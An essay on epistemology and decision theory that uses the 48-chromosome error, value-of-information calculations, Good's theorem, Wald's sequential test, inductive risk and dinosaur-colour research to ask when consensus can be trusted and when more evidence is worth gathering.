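In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws, and that new discoveries were very unlikely to replace them. Relativity and quantum mechanics soon transformed physics. Lord Kelvin had been similarly confident in an estimate of the Earth's age that turned out to be wrong. Sceptics infer from such cases that today's scientists, who are no more confident than Michelson was, may be just as wrong.

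Vickers replies that nineteenth-century physics did not meet his second condition. Its community was a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries, and he thinks a more diverse one would have been more cautious. Such a community might have been more cautious, but it would have had the same instruments and much the same observations. He adds that he can set a high bar for diversity because his conditions need not cover every fact. A high bar protects the rule from counterexamples but makes it harder to use, because an outsider cannot tell whether a community that agrees today is diverse enough. Large, diverse scientific communities are also mostly recent, so many of the claims that meet his conditions have had only a few decades in which to be proved wrong.

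Scientists have often agreed on a claim and later confirmed it by a new method. Vickers gives the example of continental drift, which geologists accepted before anyone could observe it directly. Satellite positioning now shows the continents moving. Microscopes have likewise confirmed the ring structure of benzene and the double helix of DNA. Vickers concludes that we can also trust a solid consensus about things nobody can observe directly. But the claims scientists could check may have been easier to get right than the ones they couldn't.

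The philosopher Kyle Stanford made another argument from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the rivals they have considered. This is a good reason only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists accepted and that the evidence of the time supported equally well. Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body collect in the reproductive cells and shape the child. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from hereditary material passed down the family line. If theorists as good as Darwin missed serious alternatives, today's theorists are probably missing some too.

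One reply is that modern science has far more people looking for alternatives. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may discourage radical alternatives. Vickers points out that even Stanford accepts facts such as "smoking causes cancer". So the argument threatens deep theories about unobservable processes much more than narrow claims with a short list of possible answers. The number of chromosomes in a human cell looks like one of the safest of these narrow claims, since it is a whole number and a scientist can count the chromosomes under a microscope.

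### The human chromosome count

The earliest counts of human chromosomes, from the late nineteenth century, were mostly around 24. Kevles (1985) reports in *Human Chromosomes* that cytologists (biologists who study cells) were using tissue from corpses, in which chromosomes clump together. The Belgian Hans de Winiwarter used fresh tissue from surgery and in 1912 reported 47 chromosomes in men and 48 in women.

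Theophilus Painter, at the University of Texas, then examined testicular tissue from three patients at a mental institution. In a 1921 note, *The Y-chromosome in mammals*, he gave chromosome counts ranging from 45 to 48. Balderman and Lichtman (2011), in *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*, quote his remark that the clearest cells so far showed only 46. Painter nevertheless settled on 48 for both sexes. He had some evidence for this, since he counted 24 in cells at a later stage of sperm production, which should contain half the full number. But he made that check on the same kind of tissue with the same technique, so it could repeat his error.

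*History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) reports that at least 40 studies confirmed the figure over the next 33 years. In 1952 Leo Sachs re-examined the question and declared that the correct technique had given the correct number. Martin and Lynch (2009) quote him in *Counting Things and People*, their study of how scientists count.

In the same year Tao-Chiuh Hsu, in Texas, found that a dilute salt solution made cells swell and their chromosomes spread apart. He could now see chromosomes much more clearly, but he still reported 48 in all four skin cells he counted and in 91 of 124 spleen cells. He reported 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells. He later recalled having difficulty making the count equal 48.

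Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan found the correct number of human chromosomes in Sweden in 1955, while studying chromosome shape. They grew lung cells from four embryos in culture, used a drug called colchicine to stop the cells in mid-division, and treated them briefly with a dilute solution. They squashed the cells flat instead of slicing them, so that all the chromosomes lay in one plane. In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), they reported 46 chromosomes in all but 4 of 265 cells. They then learned that another team had suspended a study of liver cells because it could not find the expected 48 chromosomes. Some photographs other researchers had already published, including one of Hsu's in a 1953 book, also fitted 46 better than 48.

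The error also affected research on Down's syndrome. Kevles describes how Ursula Mittwoch examined the reproductive cells of a man with the syndrome in 1952 and counted 24 chromosomes. This was half of the supposed normal total, which implied that the syndrome did not come from an abnormal number of chromosomes. Later in the decade, researchers in Paris found that people with the syndrome have an extra chromosome.

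An outsider in 1950 would have had little reason to doubt that humans have 48 chromosomes. Nobody surveyed the cytologists, but textbooks and review articles gave the number as fact, so it would almost certainly have passed Vickers's 95 percent test. Whether it would have passed his second condition depends on whom he counts as the relevant community. Few scientists had counted human chromosomes themselves (there were 40 studies in 33 years), but many biologists in many countries accepted and taught the number. If only those who did the counting are relevant, the case is not a counterexample to his criterion, but an outsider must then find out how many scientists have examined a claim directly, which is much harder than finding out how many accept it.

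By Oreskes's account, the count of 48 human chromosomes had received a good deal of scrutiny. Painter argued with de Winiwarter, other researchers repeated the work, and Painter even offered to send them his tissue. The scrutiny failed because most of the critics looked at similar material in similar ways. A citation study would probably have classed the count as settled too, since no rival camps remained once the early dispute had ended. Stanford's argument, at least in its usual form, would not have helped either, because everybody could conceive of 46 and Painter had seen it. Cytologists failed to take seriously the possibility that dozens of confirmations might share one fault.

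### When everyone relies on the same method

Cytologists cut tissue into thin slices and added up the chromosomes they saw in each slice of a cell, so they could count a chromosome twice if the blade had cut through it. Chromosomes also overlapped, and a bent one could look like two. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, attributes the error to a narrowing in one pair of chromosomes that made it look like two pairs joined end to end. Any of these problems could push different researchers' counts in the same direction.

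Expectation made the counts even less independent. Balderman and Lichtman report that several scientists counted 46 chromosomes and assumed their technique was at fault. *Counting human chromosomes before 1960* (2021) describes researchers who kept counting 48 even with the improved methods, until they learned to read the new images. Painter tried to guard against bias by finishing each drawing before counting its chromosomes, but he still had to decide, as he drew, where one chromosome ended and the next began.

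A calculation shows how little the extra confirmations were worth. The figures are only for illustration. Suppose that an outsider starts with even odds that the number is 48, and that every study would report 48 if it were true. If it is false, there is a 10 percent chance that the shared method has a flaw that makes every study report 48 anyway. Without such a flaw, each study has a separate 20 percent chance of reporting 48 by mistake. After $n$ studies that all report 48, the probability that the number really is 48 is

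$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^n}$$

One study raises the outsider's confidence from 50 percent to 78 percent, and a second raises it to 88 percent. Forty studies raise it only to 91 percent, and more studies using the same method can't raise it further, because they might all share a flaw. But one more study using a different method, with a separate 20 percent chance of wrongly reporting 48, would raise her confidence to 98 percent if it also reported 48, a larger increase than the last 38 studies produced together.

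An outsider should therefore count the methods behind an agreement as well as the people who share it. If all the evidence comes from one dataset, one instrument or one way of preparing samples, she should treat the agreement as little stronger than a few good studies. She should discount it further if the experts have a stake in the verdict. Oreskes and Vickers both value diversity of background, which helps to the extent that it leads people to try different methods or question a shared assumption. A different background did not have this effect on Hsu, who had trained in China but still tried to make his cells match Painter's chromosome count when he worked in Texas.

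She also has reason to ignore some of Vickers's advice and look at a little of the evidence herself. She could not have repeated forty studies, but she could have asked a cytologist who did not know the expected answer to count the chromosomes in a published photograph. She could also have asked what researchers did with counts that differed from the expected number. If researchers blame their technique for every unexpected result, the published agreement will look stronger than the observations behind it.

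Tjio and Levan had examined only lung cells, so they declined to state a chromosome number for the whole species until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm, the kind of tissue Painter had used. Charles Ford and John Hamerton checked them later in 1956. They found 23 chromosomes in cells that should contain half the full number, which agreed with a total of 46.

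## Deciding whether more evidence is worth gathering

Tjio and Levan could leave the human chromosome number open until somebody had examined another tissue, but an assessor who must accept or reject a system usually has to spend money or delay her decision to get more evidence. She therefore needs to estimate what that evidence would be worth. Decision theorists use the term *value of information* for how much she can expect the evidence to improve her decision, before subtracting the money and time needed to gather it. A result that could not change her decision has no value in this sense.

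### A worked example

Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of being faulty. Accepting a faulty system causes a loss of 1,000, accepting a sound one causes no loss, and rejecting either causes a loss of 30. A test catches 90 percent of faulty systems but gives a false alarm on 10 percent of sound ones.

Without the test, the assessor should reject, because accepting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, while rejecting has a loss of 30.

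Suppose she runs the test first. The chance that the system is faulty and passes is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The chance that it is sound and passes is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The total chance of a pass is therefore 0.86, and the chance of a fault after a pass is 0.005 / 0.86, or 0.58 percent. The same steps give the figures for a failed test.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance of a fault after it | Expected cost of accepting | Better choice |
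|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 86% | 0.58% | 5.8 | Accept |
| Fail | 14% | 32% | 321 | Reject, for 30 |

The test reduces her expected cost from 30 to 0.86 × 5.8 + 0.14 × 30 = 9.2, so she should run it if it costs less than the difference, 20.8. Even a perfect test would be worth only 28.5, because there would still be a 5 percent chance that she would have to reject the system at a cost of 30.

Suppose the system passes the first test. It then has an 89.5 percent chance of passing a second, independent test, in which case she accepts it, as she would have done anyway. If it fails the second test, which has a 10.5 percent chance of happening, the chance of a fault goes back up to 5 percent. Accepting the system would then have an expected cost of 50, so she rejects it at a cost of 30 and saves 20. A 10.5 percent chance of saving 20 is worth about 2.1. If the second test costs more than that,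 she should accept the system without running it.

That figure assumes that she must decide right after the second test. If she could also buy a third, a failure on the second would put her back where she started, with a test available that is worth 20.8, or 17.8 after subtracting its price of 3. This possibility adds 10.5 percent of 17.8, or about 1.9, to the value of the second test. The second test is then worth about 4.0, which is more than its price, so she should buy it.

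After two passes, one further test is worth nothing on its own, because even a failure would raise the chance of a fault to only 0.58 percent, and she would still accept.

### Planning research by its value

Health economists use the same reasoning to decide which medical research to pay for. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, set out a procedure:

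1. Build a model of the decision, with the options, their outcomes and the uncertain quantities on which the outcomes depend.
2. Give every uncertain quantity a probability distribution. Leaving one out because there is little evidence about it amounts to treating it as certain.
3. Calculate what perfect information about everything would be worth. If research would cost more than that, stop.
4. Calculate what perfect information about particular quantities would be worth. A quantity can be very uncertain and still not matter to the decision.
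5. Estimate how much a specific study, of a given size and design, would improve the decision, and subtract its cost. Choose the design with the largest net benefit. If no design has a positive one, decide on the existing evidence.

In one example, a health service has to choose between three treatments, and five scenarios are equally likely. Treatment Y does best on average, with 13 units of health per patient, but another treatment would be better in three of the five scenarios, so there is a 60 percent chance that Y is the wrong choice. Someone who knew which scenario was real could always pick the best treatment and would average 15 units. Perfect information is therefore worth only 2 units per patient, or about $47 million over five years with 100 patients a year. Information about a system that will run only once has to be worth its cost for a single decision, unless it also helps with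 later systems.

The calculation depends on its starting probabilities. A cytologist in 1950 who was 99.9 percent sure that humans have 48 chromosomes would have placed little value on a recount by a new method, though the field needed one. A fault that nobody has thought of doesn't appear in the model, so tests that might reveal it look worthless. An assessor can partly correct for this by checking how the answer would change if her starting probability of being wrong were ten times higher.

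Working out the value of evidence also takes time. Weatherson points out that a simple rule, such as always checking that the door is locked, may work better than deciding each time whether it is worth checking. The same reasoning justifies routine inspections, even when the inspector is nearly sure of the result.

### Free evidence and Good's theorem

An assessor should arguably always run a test that uses no resources, and the statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and reports that Frank Ramsey sketched the result in the 1920s. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

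Write $P(e)$ for the probability of test result $e$, and $EU(a \mid e)$ for the expected utility of act $a$ after that result. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person deciding. The theorem is then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

On the left side, she picks the best act after seeing the result, while on the right side she picks one act to cover every result. The left side cannot be smaller, because after seeing the result she can still do what she would have done without it. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, as with the third test in the example. The theorem is about expectations, so a misleading result can still lead her to a worse decision.

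*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions. The person's choice of act must not affect which state of the world is real. She must be dynamically consistent, meaning that she will later choose as she now plans to. Her starting probabilities must be "proper", so that they add up to one, and countably additive, so that they add up correctly over infinitely many possibilities. Gathering the evidence must also be free and must not change what she is deciding about. Skyrms illustrates that last requirement with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he lit it to check. Firing an explosive bolt to find out whether it works also uses up the thing being tested.

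The assessor must also be certain that she will respond to the evidence correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people have good reason to doubt this about themselves, and that the doubt can make it rational to refuse free evidence. Suppose the system in the example has passed two tests and someone offers a third for free. The assessor should accept the system whatever the result, but she knows that a failure would alarm her into rejecting it. The chance of a failure is 10 percent, and if it happened she would take a loss of 30 by rejecting the system, when accepting it would carry an expected loss of only 5.8. The free test would therefore make her worse off by 2.4 on average.

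A stranger exception comes from Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a version in which the hand of an unmarked clock points to one of four positions, numbered here from 1 to 4. A distant glance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves 1, 2 and 4, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. The glance misleads in the same way wherever the hand points. Someone who looks and then bets on whichever of odd or even seems likelier will always lose, and should prefer not to look. The example works only if people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is, since otherwise the observer could work out that the hand is at the middle of the three remaining positions. Ahmed and Salow accept that this is contentious, but they think the example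 is enough to show that the theorem is not a platitude.

Other exceptions depend on rejecting the standard theory of rational choice. Ye describes a risk-averse person who prefers a safe lottery to a risky one but would switch if she learned that the safe lottery's worst outcomes had not happened, so she would rather not find out whether they had. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* discusses a similar conflict for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them.

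Most of these difficulties shrink if the assessor decides before the test what she will do after each result. Ye argues that free evidence is always worth having for someone who is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. Ahmed and Salow similarly propose that a rational person makes her action depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, even if she never learns the answer. She could, for example, program a computer to act on it. An assessor who doubts that she will follow her plan can write down "accept after two passes, whatever a third test shows" and ask a colleague to hold her to it.

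### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, such as 1,000, and call a design better if it won more than 53 percent of them. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see much earlier that one design was better. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

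Wald's method compares two hypotheses, such as "the system is faulty" and "the system is sound". After each result, the tester calculates the *likelihood ratio* $L$, which is the probability of all the results so far if the system is faulty, divided by their probability if it is sound. She rejects the system if $L$ reaches an upper threshold $A$, accepts it if $L$ falls to a lower threshold $B$, and otherwise tests again. To set the thresholds, she chooses the chance $\alpha$ of rejecting a sound system and the chance $\beta$ of accepting a faulty one that she is willing to tolerate:

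$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With the test from the earlier example, each failure multiplies $L$ by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and each pass divides it by 9. If the tester tolerates an $\alpha$ of 5 percent and a $\beta$ of 10 percent, then $A$ is 18 and $B$ is about 0.105. One pass takes $L$ from 1 to 0.111, which is just above $B$, so she tests again. She stops once the numbers of passes and failures differ by two.

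This rule makes each kind of error 1.2 percent of the time. The rates are below the tester's targets because $L$ moves in large jumps and overshoots the thresholds. QuantEcon found the same effect in 20,000 simulated runs with a different kind of data, where targets of 5 and 10 percent produced error rates of 1.2 and 2.2 percent. In the example, the tester needs 2.4 tests on average, while a plan with a fixed number of tests would need five to make errors as rarely. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

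The error rates hold only for the two hypotheses the tester compared. If the system has a subtler fault that the test catches only half the time, the same rule will accept the system half the time.

Wald's tester chooses her error rates directly. A Bayesian tester starts with a prior probability and works out the stopping thresholds from the loss each error would cause and the loss each further observation would add. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* sets the loss per observation at 1.25 and raises the loss for each kind of error from 25 to 100 so that the rule takes more observations before it stops.

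### Optional stopping

Wald's thresholds allow for the tester looking at the data after every result, which ordinary significance tests do not. A result is *significant* at the 5 percent level if data at least that extreme would occur no more than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each check an accurate pressure gauge for bias. If each takes 100 readings and does one significance test at the end, about 50 will wrongly report a bias. If each instead tests after every ten readings and stops as soon as it gets a significant result, about 190 will. If they test after every reading, about 370 will. With no limit on the number of readings, all of them would eventually report a bias.

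Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead people over many uses, so they take these figures to show that a tester's plan for stopping affects the strength of her evidence. They can correct for this by using a stricter significance threshold at each look. With ten looks, a threshold of about 1.1 percent each time keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5 percent.

Bayesians object that the plan for when to stop testing is a fact about the tester, not about the device. Suppose that a valve opens in 9 of 12 trials and sticks on the last one, and an engineer wants to know whether it opens more than half the time. If she had planned to run 12 trials, a valve that opens half the time would do at least this well 7.3 percent of the time. If she had planned to stop when the valve stuck for the third time, the figure would be 3.3 percent. The same result is therefore significant at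 the 5 percent level under the second plan but not the first. If the valve opens with probability $p$, however, the probability of that exact sequence is $p^9(1-p)^3$ under both plans. Bayes' rule uses only this probability and the prior, so it gives the same answer under both.

Repeated looks are less likely to fool a Bayesian than the gauge example might suggest. If a system is sound, the chance that the likelihood ratio against it will ever reach 18 is at most 1 in 18. This protection weakens if the prior is bad. A Bayesian who spreads her prior evenly over every possible size of bias, without limit, has an improper prior of the kind that Good's theorem excludes. A tester who took readings for long enough could be sure of convincing her that an accurate gauge was biased.

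If an assessor has all the data and a prior she can defend, the Bayesian answer seems right, and she doesn't need to ask why the testing stopped. But a regulator who approves hundreds of products based on manufacturers' tests may not trust the manufacturers' priors, and she wants to limit how often the whole process lets a bad product through. Frequentist rules give her that limit. On either view, a manufacturer who tests a system until it passes and reports only the pass is hiding evidence.

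### Inductive risk

In the worked example, accepting the system is the better choice only if the chance of a fault is below 30 / 1,000, or 3 percent. One passed test is enough to bring the chance below that threshold. If accepting a faulty system would cost 100,000 instead of 1,000, the chance would have to be below 0.03 percent, and the system would need to pass three tests in a row. A higher chance of a fault is acceptable when rejection would do more harm, for example when patients will die without a new drug.

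Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the same is true of science in general. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, weighed by the harm each error would do. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the claim that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem in that form.

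The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that a scientist's job is to report how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept it, and that the decision should be left to whoever has to act. One reason is that different people use the same finding for different purposes. A 0.58 percent chance of a fault justifies accepting the system when a fault would cost 1,000 but not when it would cost 100,000, so a report that said only "accepted" would mislead the user facing the larger loss.

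Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 0.58 percent accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.58 percent, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. This is his weakest step, because a person can be 70 percent confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer. She argued that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk* quotes her view that they should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at different times and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than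 leaving them out. Similarly, the test's 90 percent detection rate in the worked example came from trials in which somebody had to decide what counted as a fault. Douglas does not treat values as evidence, however, so wanting a system to be safe is not a reason to believe that it is.

A defender of Jeffrey can say that the pathologist should report her doubts about each slide and include them in the final probability. That is good practice when a few choices matter, and an assessor can ask for the result under each of them, but a study involves too many small judgements to report them all. Isaac Levi objected instead that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only the second depends on practical values, but a person who signs a safety assessment is doing both.

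*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of the defence concerns the form in which advisers must report their results. For instance, if a ministry wants risks graded as low, medium or high, somebody has to decide which grade a risk of 0.58 percent belongs in. The ministry can make part of that decision itself by publishing official limits for each grade.

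### Whether knowledge depends on stakes

Rudner's argument is about accepting a claim, but some philosophers think that stakes also affect whether a person *knows* it. Suppose a couple go to their bank on a Friday to make a deposit and see a long queue. The husband remembers the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he suggests coming back tomorrow. If little depends on the deposit, it seems natural to say he knows the bank will be open. If they will lose their house unless the money is in by Monday, many people would hesitate to say so, although his evidence is the same.

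Weatherson defends a theory of this kind, on which knowledge, belief and even evidence depend on a person's interests. He thinks beliefs serve mainly as starting points for further inquiry. On such a view, an assessor who has seen one pass might be able to take it for granted, and so know, that the system is sound when a fault would cost 1,000, but not when it would cost 100,000.

Weatherson replies to three objections to the theory that knowledge depends on interests. The first is that people often seem to know things that they should still check, like the surgeon who knows which kidney to remove. He replies that an inquirer can have good reason to set aside what she knows while she checks it. The second is that simple versions of the theory give implausible results when someone is choosing between two nearly identical options. He blames the assumption that people should always maximise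 expected utility, which ignores the time and effort that deliberating takes. The third is that the theory makes odd remarks true, such as "she knew that the system was sound until the lawyers raised their estimate of the damages". He attributes their oddness to the old idea that knowledge is justified true belief, and argues that most plausible ways of dealing with Gettier cases make knowledge depend on interests anyway.

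His opponents can say that the husband knows in both cases that the bank will be open, but that when the house is at stake he needs more than knowledge before he acts. On this view, whether he knows doesn't depend on the stakes, but people can know things that they cannot safely rely on. The two sides would give an assessor the same advice about whether to run another test, but would disagree about what she may write afterwards. If knowledge depends on stakes, "we know that the system is sound" can be true in her report and false for a later user who has more to lose. She can avoid the problem by stating the probability she reached and the losses she assumed, so that the later user can work out whether to test again.

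## Finding out whether evidence is exhausted or out of reach

Calculating what a test is worth assumes that someone can run it. When an assessor cannot get the evidence she wants, she needs to know why. The evidence may exist but not have been collected, or it may be out of reach because of law, cost or the limits of current instruments. It may have been destroyed. It is also possible that no evidence could decide the question. If she mistakes the reason, she may give up on a question that a week's work would answer, or continue a search that cannot succeed.

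She can separate the four situations by asking these questions in order:

1. Would anything observable ever be different if the claim were false? If not, no possible evidence would decide the question.
2. Would that difference have left a trace, and has anything erased it since?
3. If the trace survives, can anyone read it with the methods, money and permissions available now?
4. Has anyone looked for it, using a method that would have found it?

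For the assessor of the explosive bolts, the factory records are uncollected evidence until she reads them, and they would be destroyed evidence if they burned. The state of the explosive is out of reach if no laboratory with a neutron source will take the bolts. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the crew is acceptable is a question about values, so no evidence about the bolts could settle it.

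She can usually answer the fourth question by checking what people have already done. Her answers to the second and third depend on theories about how traces form, decay and become readable, and those theories may be wrong.

### Temporary and permanent underdetermination

Evidence *underdetermines* a choice between theories when it supports incompatible theories equally well. An extreme example is the suggestion that God created the universe five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories. Any possible observation would fit that theory as well as it fits the usual account of the universe's history. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, the philosopher Derek Turner (2015) calls this global underdetermination and notes that such doubts have little to do with scientific practice.

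*Local* underdetermination affects particular questions. Turner calls two hypotheses locally underdetermined if they are genuine rivals, all the current evidence supports them equally, they are about equally simple and explanatory, and background theories give some reason to think that no future evidence will favor one over the other.

A tie between rival theories is permanent if evidence that would break it will never be available, and temporary otherwise. People can only infer that a tie is permanent from what they believe about how the evidence forms and survives, so a question that looks permanently unanswerable one year can become answerable the next. Some ties may also go unnoticed because, as Stanford argued, scientists often fail to think of the rival theory.

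### How many traces an event leaves

Carol Cleland (2002) argues that scientists who study the distant past are better placed than they may seem, because an event typically leaves many more traces than anyone needs to infer that it happened. The philosopher David Lewis called this the *asymmetry of overdetermination*. When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters across the room, and a few of the pieces are enough to show what happened. Preventing the accident would have been easy, but removing every sign of it afterwards would mean finding each splinter separately. Criminals have the same difficulty, since wiping away a footprint does not remove the fingerprints.

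Investigators can therefore often find what Cleland calls a *smoking gun*, a trace that shows one hypothesis to be a better explanation than its rivals. Before 1980, scientists had proposed disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid to explain the extinction of the dinosaurs. Luis and Walter Alvarez then found about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium in the layer of rock from the time of the extinction, when the normal level is about 0.3. Only huge eruptions or an asteroid could plausibly have put it there. Other researchers found quartz in the same layer with a kind of damage that occurs only at impact craters and nuclear explosion sites. Most geologists then accepted that an asteroid had struck. Palaeontologists wanted further evidence that it had caused the extinction, and detailed studies of fossil ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, later provided some.

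Turner argued that history also erases traces. He illustrated this with Elliott Sober's example of a ball released from the rim of a bowl. Once the ball rests at the bottom, you can't tell from its position where it started. Sober and Mike Steel later proved that information about the past decays exponentially under certain conditions. One condition is that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how that state arose.

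A simple case shows what exponential decay does to evidence. Suppose a mark records "yes" or "no", and each century there is a 10 percent chance that it flips. After $n$ centuries, the chance that it still gives the original answer is

$$\frac{1 + 0.8^n}{2}$$

After ten centuries, a single mark has a 55 percent chance of being right, so it is nearly useless. But if there were 100 marks, each flipping independently, the majority would be right about 86 percent of the time. After fifty centuries, even the majority of a million marks would do little better than a coin toss. Whether a question about the past can still be answered therefore depends on how many independent traces there were and how fast they decay.

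In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* (2011), Cleland replied to Turner that her thesis is more than a metaphysical claim, because it rests on well-tested physics, including the second law of thermodynamics and the fact that waves spread outwards. This physics supports the general thesis well, but it does not settle any particular case. Cleland grants that traces can fade until they disappear, and that some may be too small or scattered for any human to decode. An assessor can learn no more from a trace that nobody will ever be able to decode than from one that has been destroyed. For example, the ball warms the bowl very slightly as it comes to rest, but nobody could work back from that warmth to the point of release.

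Events also leave more evidence that they happened than of their details. A flight computer that loses power may leave plenty of signs that it failed but none of what was in its memory just before. Turner now thinks philosophers should stop arguing for general optimism or pessimism about the past, because how much information survives is an empirical question. An assessor should therefore study the process that would have created or erased the evidence in her case.

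### The colours of the dinosaurs

Turner came to this view after one of his own predictions failed. In 2005 and 2007, he used dinosaur colours as an example of local underdetermination and predicted that scientists would probably never discover them. According to *Elaborate plumage patterning in a Cretaceous bird* (2018), researchers had long thought colour in fossil vertebrates "essentially unknowable", because the pigments and structures that produce it did not seem to survive.

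In 2006, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student at Yale, was looking at fossil squid ink under a microscope when he saw tiny balls almost identical to those in fresh ink. As Andrea Lius reports in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, he wondered whether they were *melanosomes*, the cell structures that hold the pigment melanin. In living birds, melanosomes with mostly black pigment are long and sausage-shaped, while those with mostly reddish pigment are round. If melanosomes survived in fossil feathers, their shape might reveal the feathers' colours.

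Palaeontologists, including Vinther's supervisor Derek Briggs, had seen such objects in fossil feathers before and taken them for bacteria. Vinther, Briggs and colleagues tested the two explanations in *The colour of fossil feathers* (2008) by examining a feather from Brazil with dark and light bands. Bacteria feeding on a feather should be all over it, whereas melanosomes should be only where the feather was dark. The team found the objects only in the dark bands.

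In 2010 Vinther's team compared 29 samples from the feathered dinosaur *Anchiornis* with feathers of living birds and concluded that it had a mostly grey body, black-and-white wings and a reddish-brown crest. A rival group found reddish-brown tones in the tail of another dinosaur, *Sinosauropteryx*. *Molecular composition and ultrastructure of Jurassic paravian feathers* (2015) later reported chemical traces of the black pigment itself in an *Anchiornis* specimen.

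The question is only partly settled. Maria McNamara, a palaeontologist at University College Cork, heated and compressed modern feathers to imitate fossilization and found that their melanosomes changed shape. She also points to a 2019 study by Vinther and others in which the method identified feather colours correctly only 62 percent of the time, and contrasts this with the 95 percent confidence scientists usually demand. Accuracy and statistical confidence are different measures, but a method that is wrong 38 percent of the time gives only modest support to any single colour. Vinther answers that the method does well with black and reddish-brown but has more trouble telling grey from some blues.

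Colour is even harder to infer from skin. In 2025 a team claimed to have found evidence of colour patterns in the skin of sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs. Rossi and McNamara (2026), in *The colour of sauropod skin*, reply that melanosome shape is related to colour in feathers but not in skin. They add that the team measured only 16 or 32 melanosomes per sample, when at least 50 is normal, and that rock partly hid many of the ones measured. As Turner expected, answering one question has raised finer ones that the same evidence cannot decide.

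The evidence about feathers had been available all along. Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but they believed that fossilization had destroyed the colour, so nobody looked in the right way. Turner uses the case to illustrate what the philosopher Adrian Currie calls the "methodological omnivory" of historical scientists, who will use any method that might extract information from the record. In this case they combined electron microscopy, comparison with living birds, X-ray chemistry and artificial fossilization. Vinther's idea came from squid, which shows why an assessor should ask people from other specialities what they could measure in the remaining material before she declares evidence lost.

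### Weinberg's mice and reactors

Some evidence is out of reach because collecting it would take an impractical amount of work. Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), which introduced the term "trans-scientific", uses the example of low radiation doses. Experiments at high doses showed that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that regulators then allowed, would raise the rate by 0.5 percent. Weinberg reports that detecting such an increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence, and 195 million at 60 percent.

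He does not show the working, but a standard calculation comes close to both figures. Suppose that experimenters divide $N$ mice equally between an exposed group and an unexposed one. A fraction $r$ of the unexposed mice have a mutation that the experimenters can recognise, and radiation raises that fraction by a proportion $\delta$. For the expected difference between the groups to exceed what chance would explain,

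$$N = \frac{4z^2}{r\,\delta^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and 0.253 for 60 percent. Here $\delta$ is 0.005. Setting $r$ at 5.4 in 100,000 gives 8 billion mice for the higher confidence level and 190 million for the lower. Even the larger experiment would miss a real effect half the time, because chance makes the observed difference smaller than the expected one as often as it makes it larger.

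The number is so large because the effect is so small. Since $\delta$ is squared, an effect one-tenth the size needs 100 times as many mice. A dose 30 times higher would need about 1/900 as many, or around 9 million, and Weinberg gives about 10 million. He also mentions indirect evidence that, at low doses, the effect of X-rays falls more than proportionally as the dose falls. He calls this evidence suggestive but not definitive, because it still relies on extrapolation from high doses. So an assessor who cannot do the direct experiment may still have some evidence about the answer.

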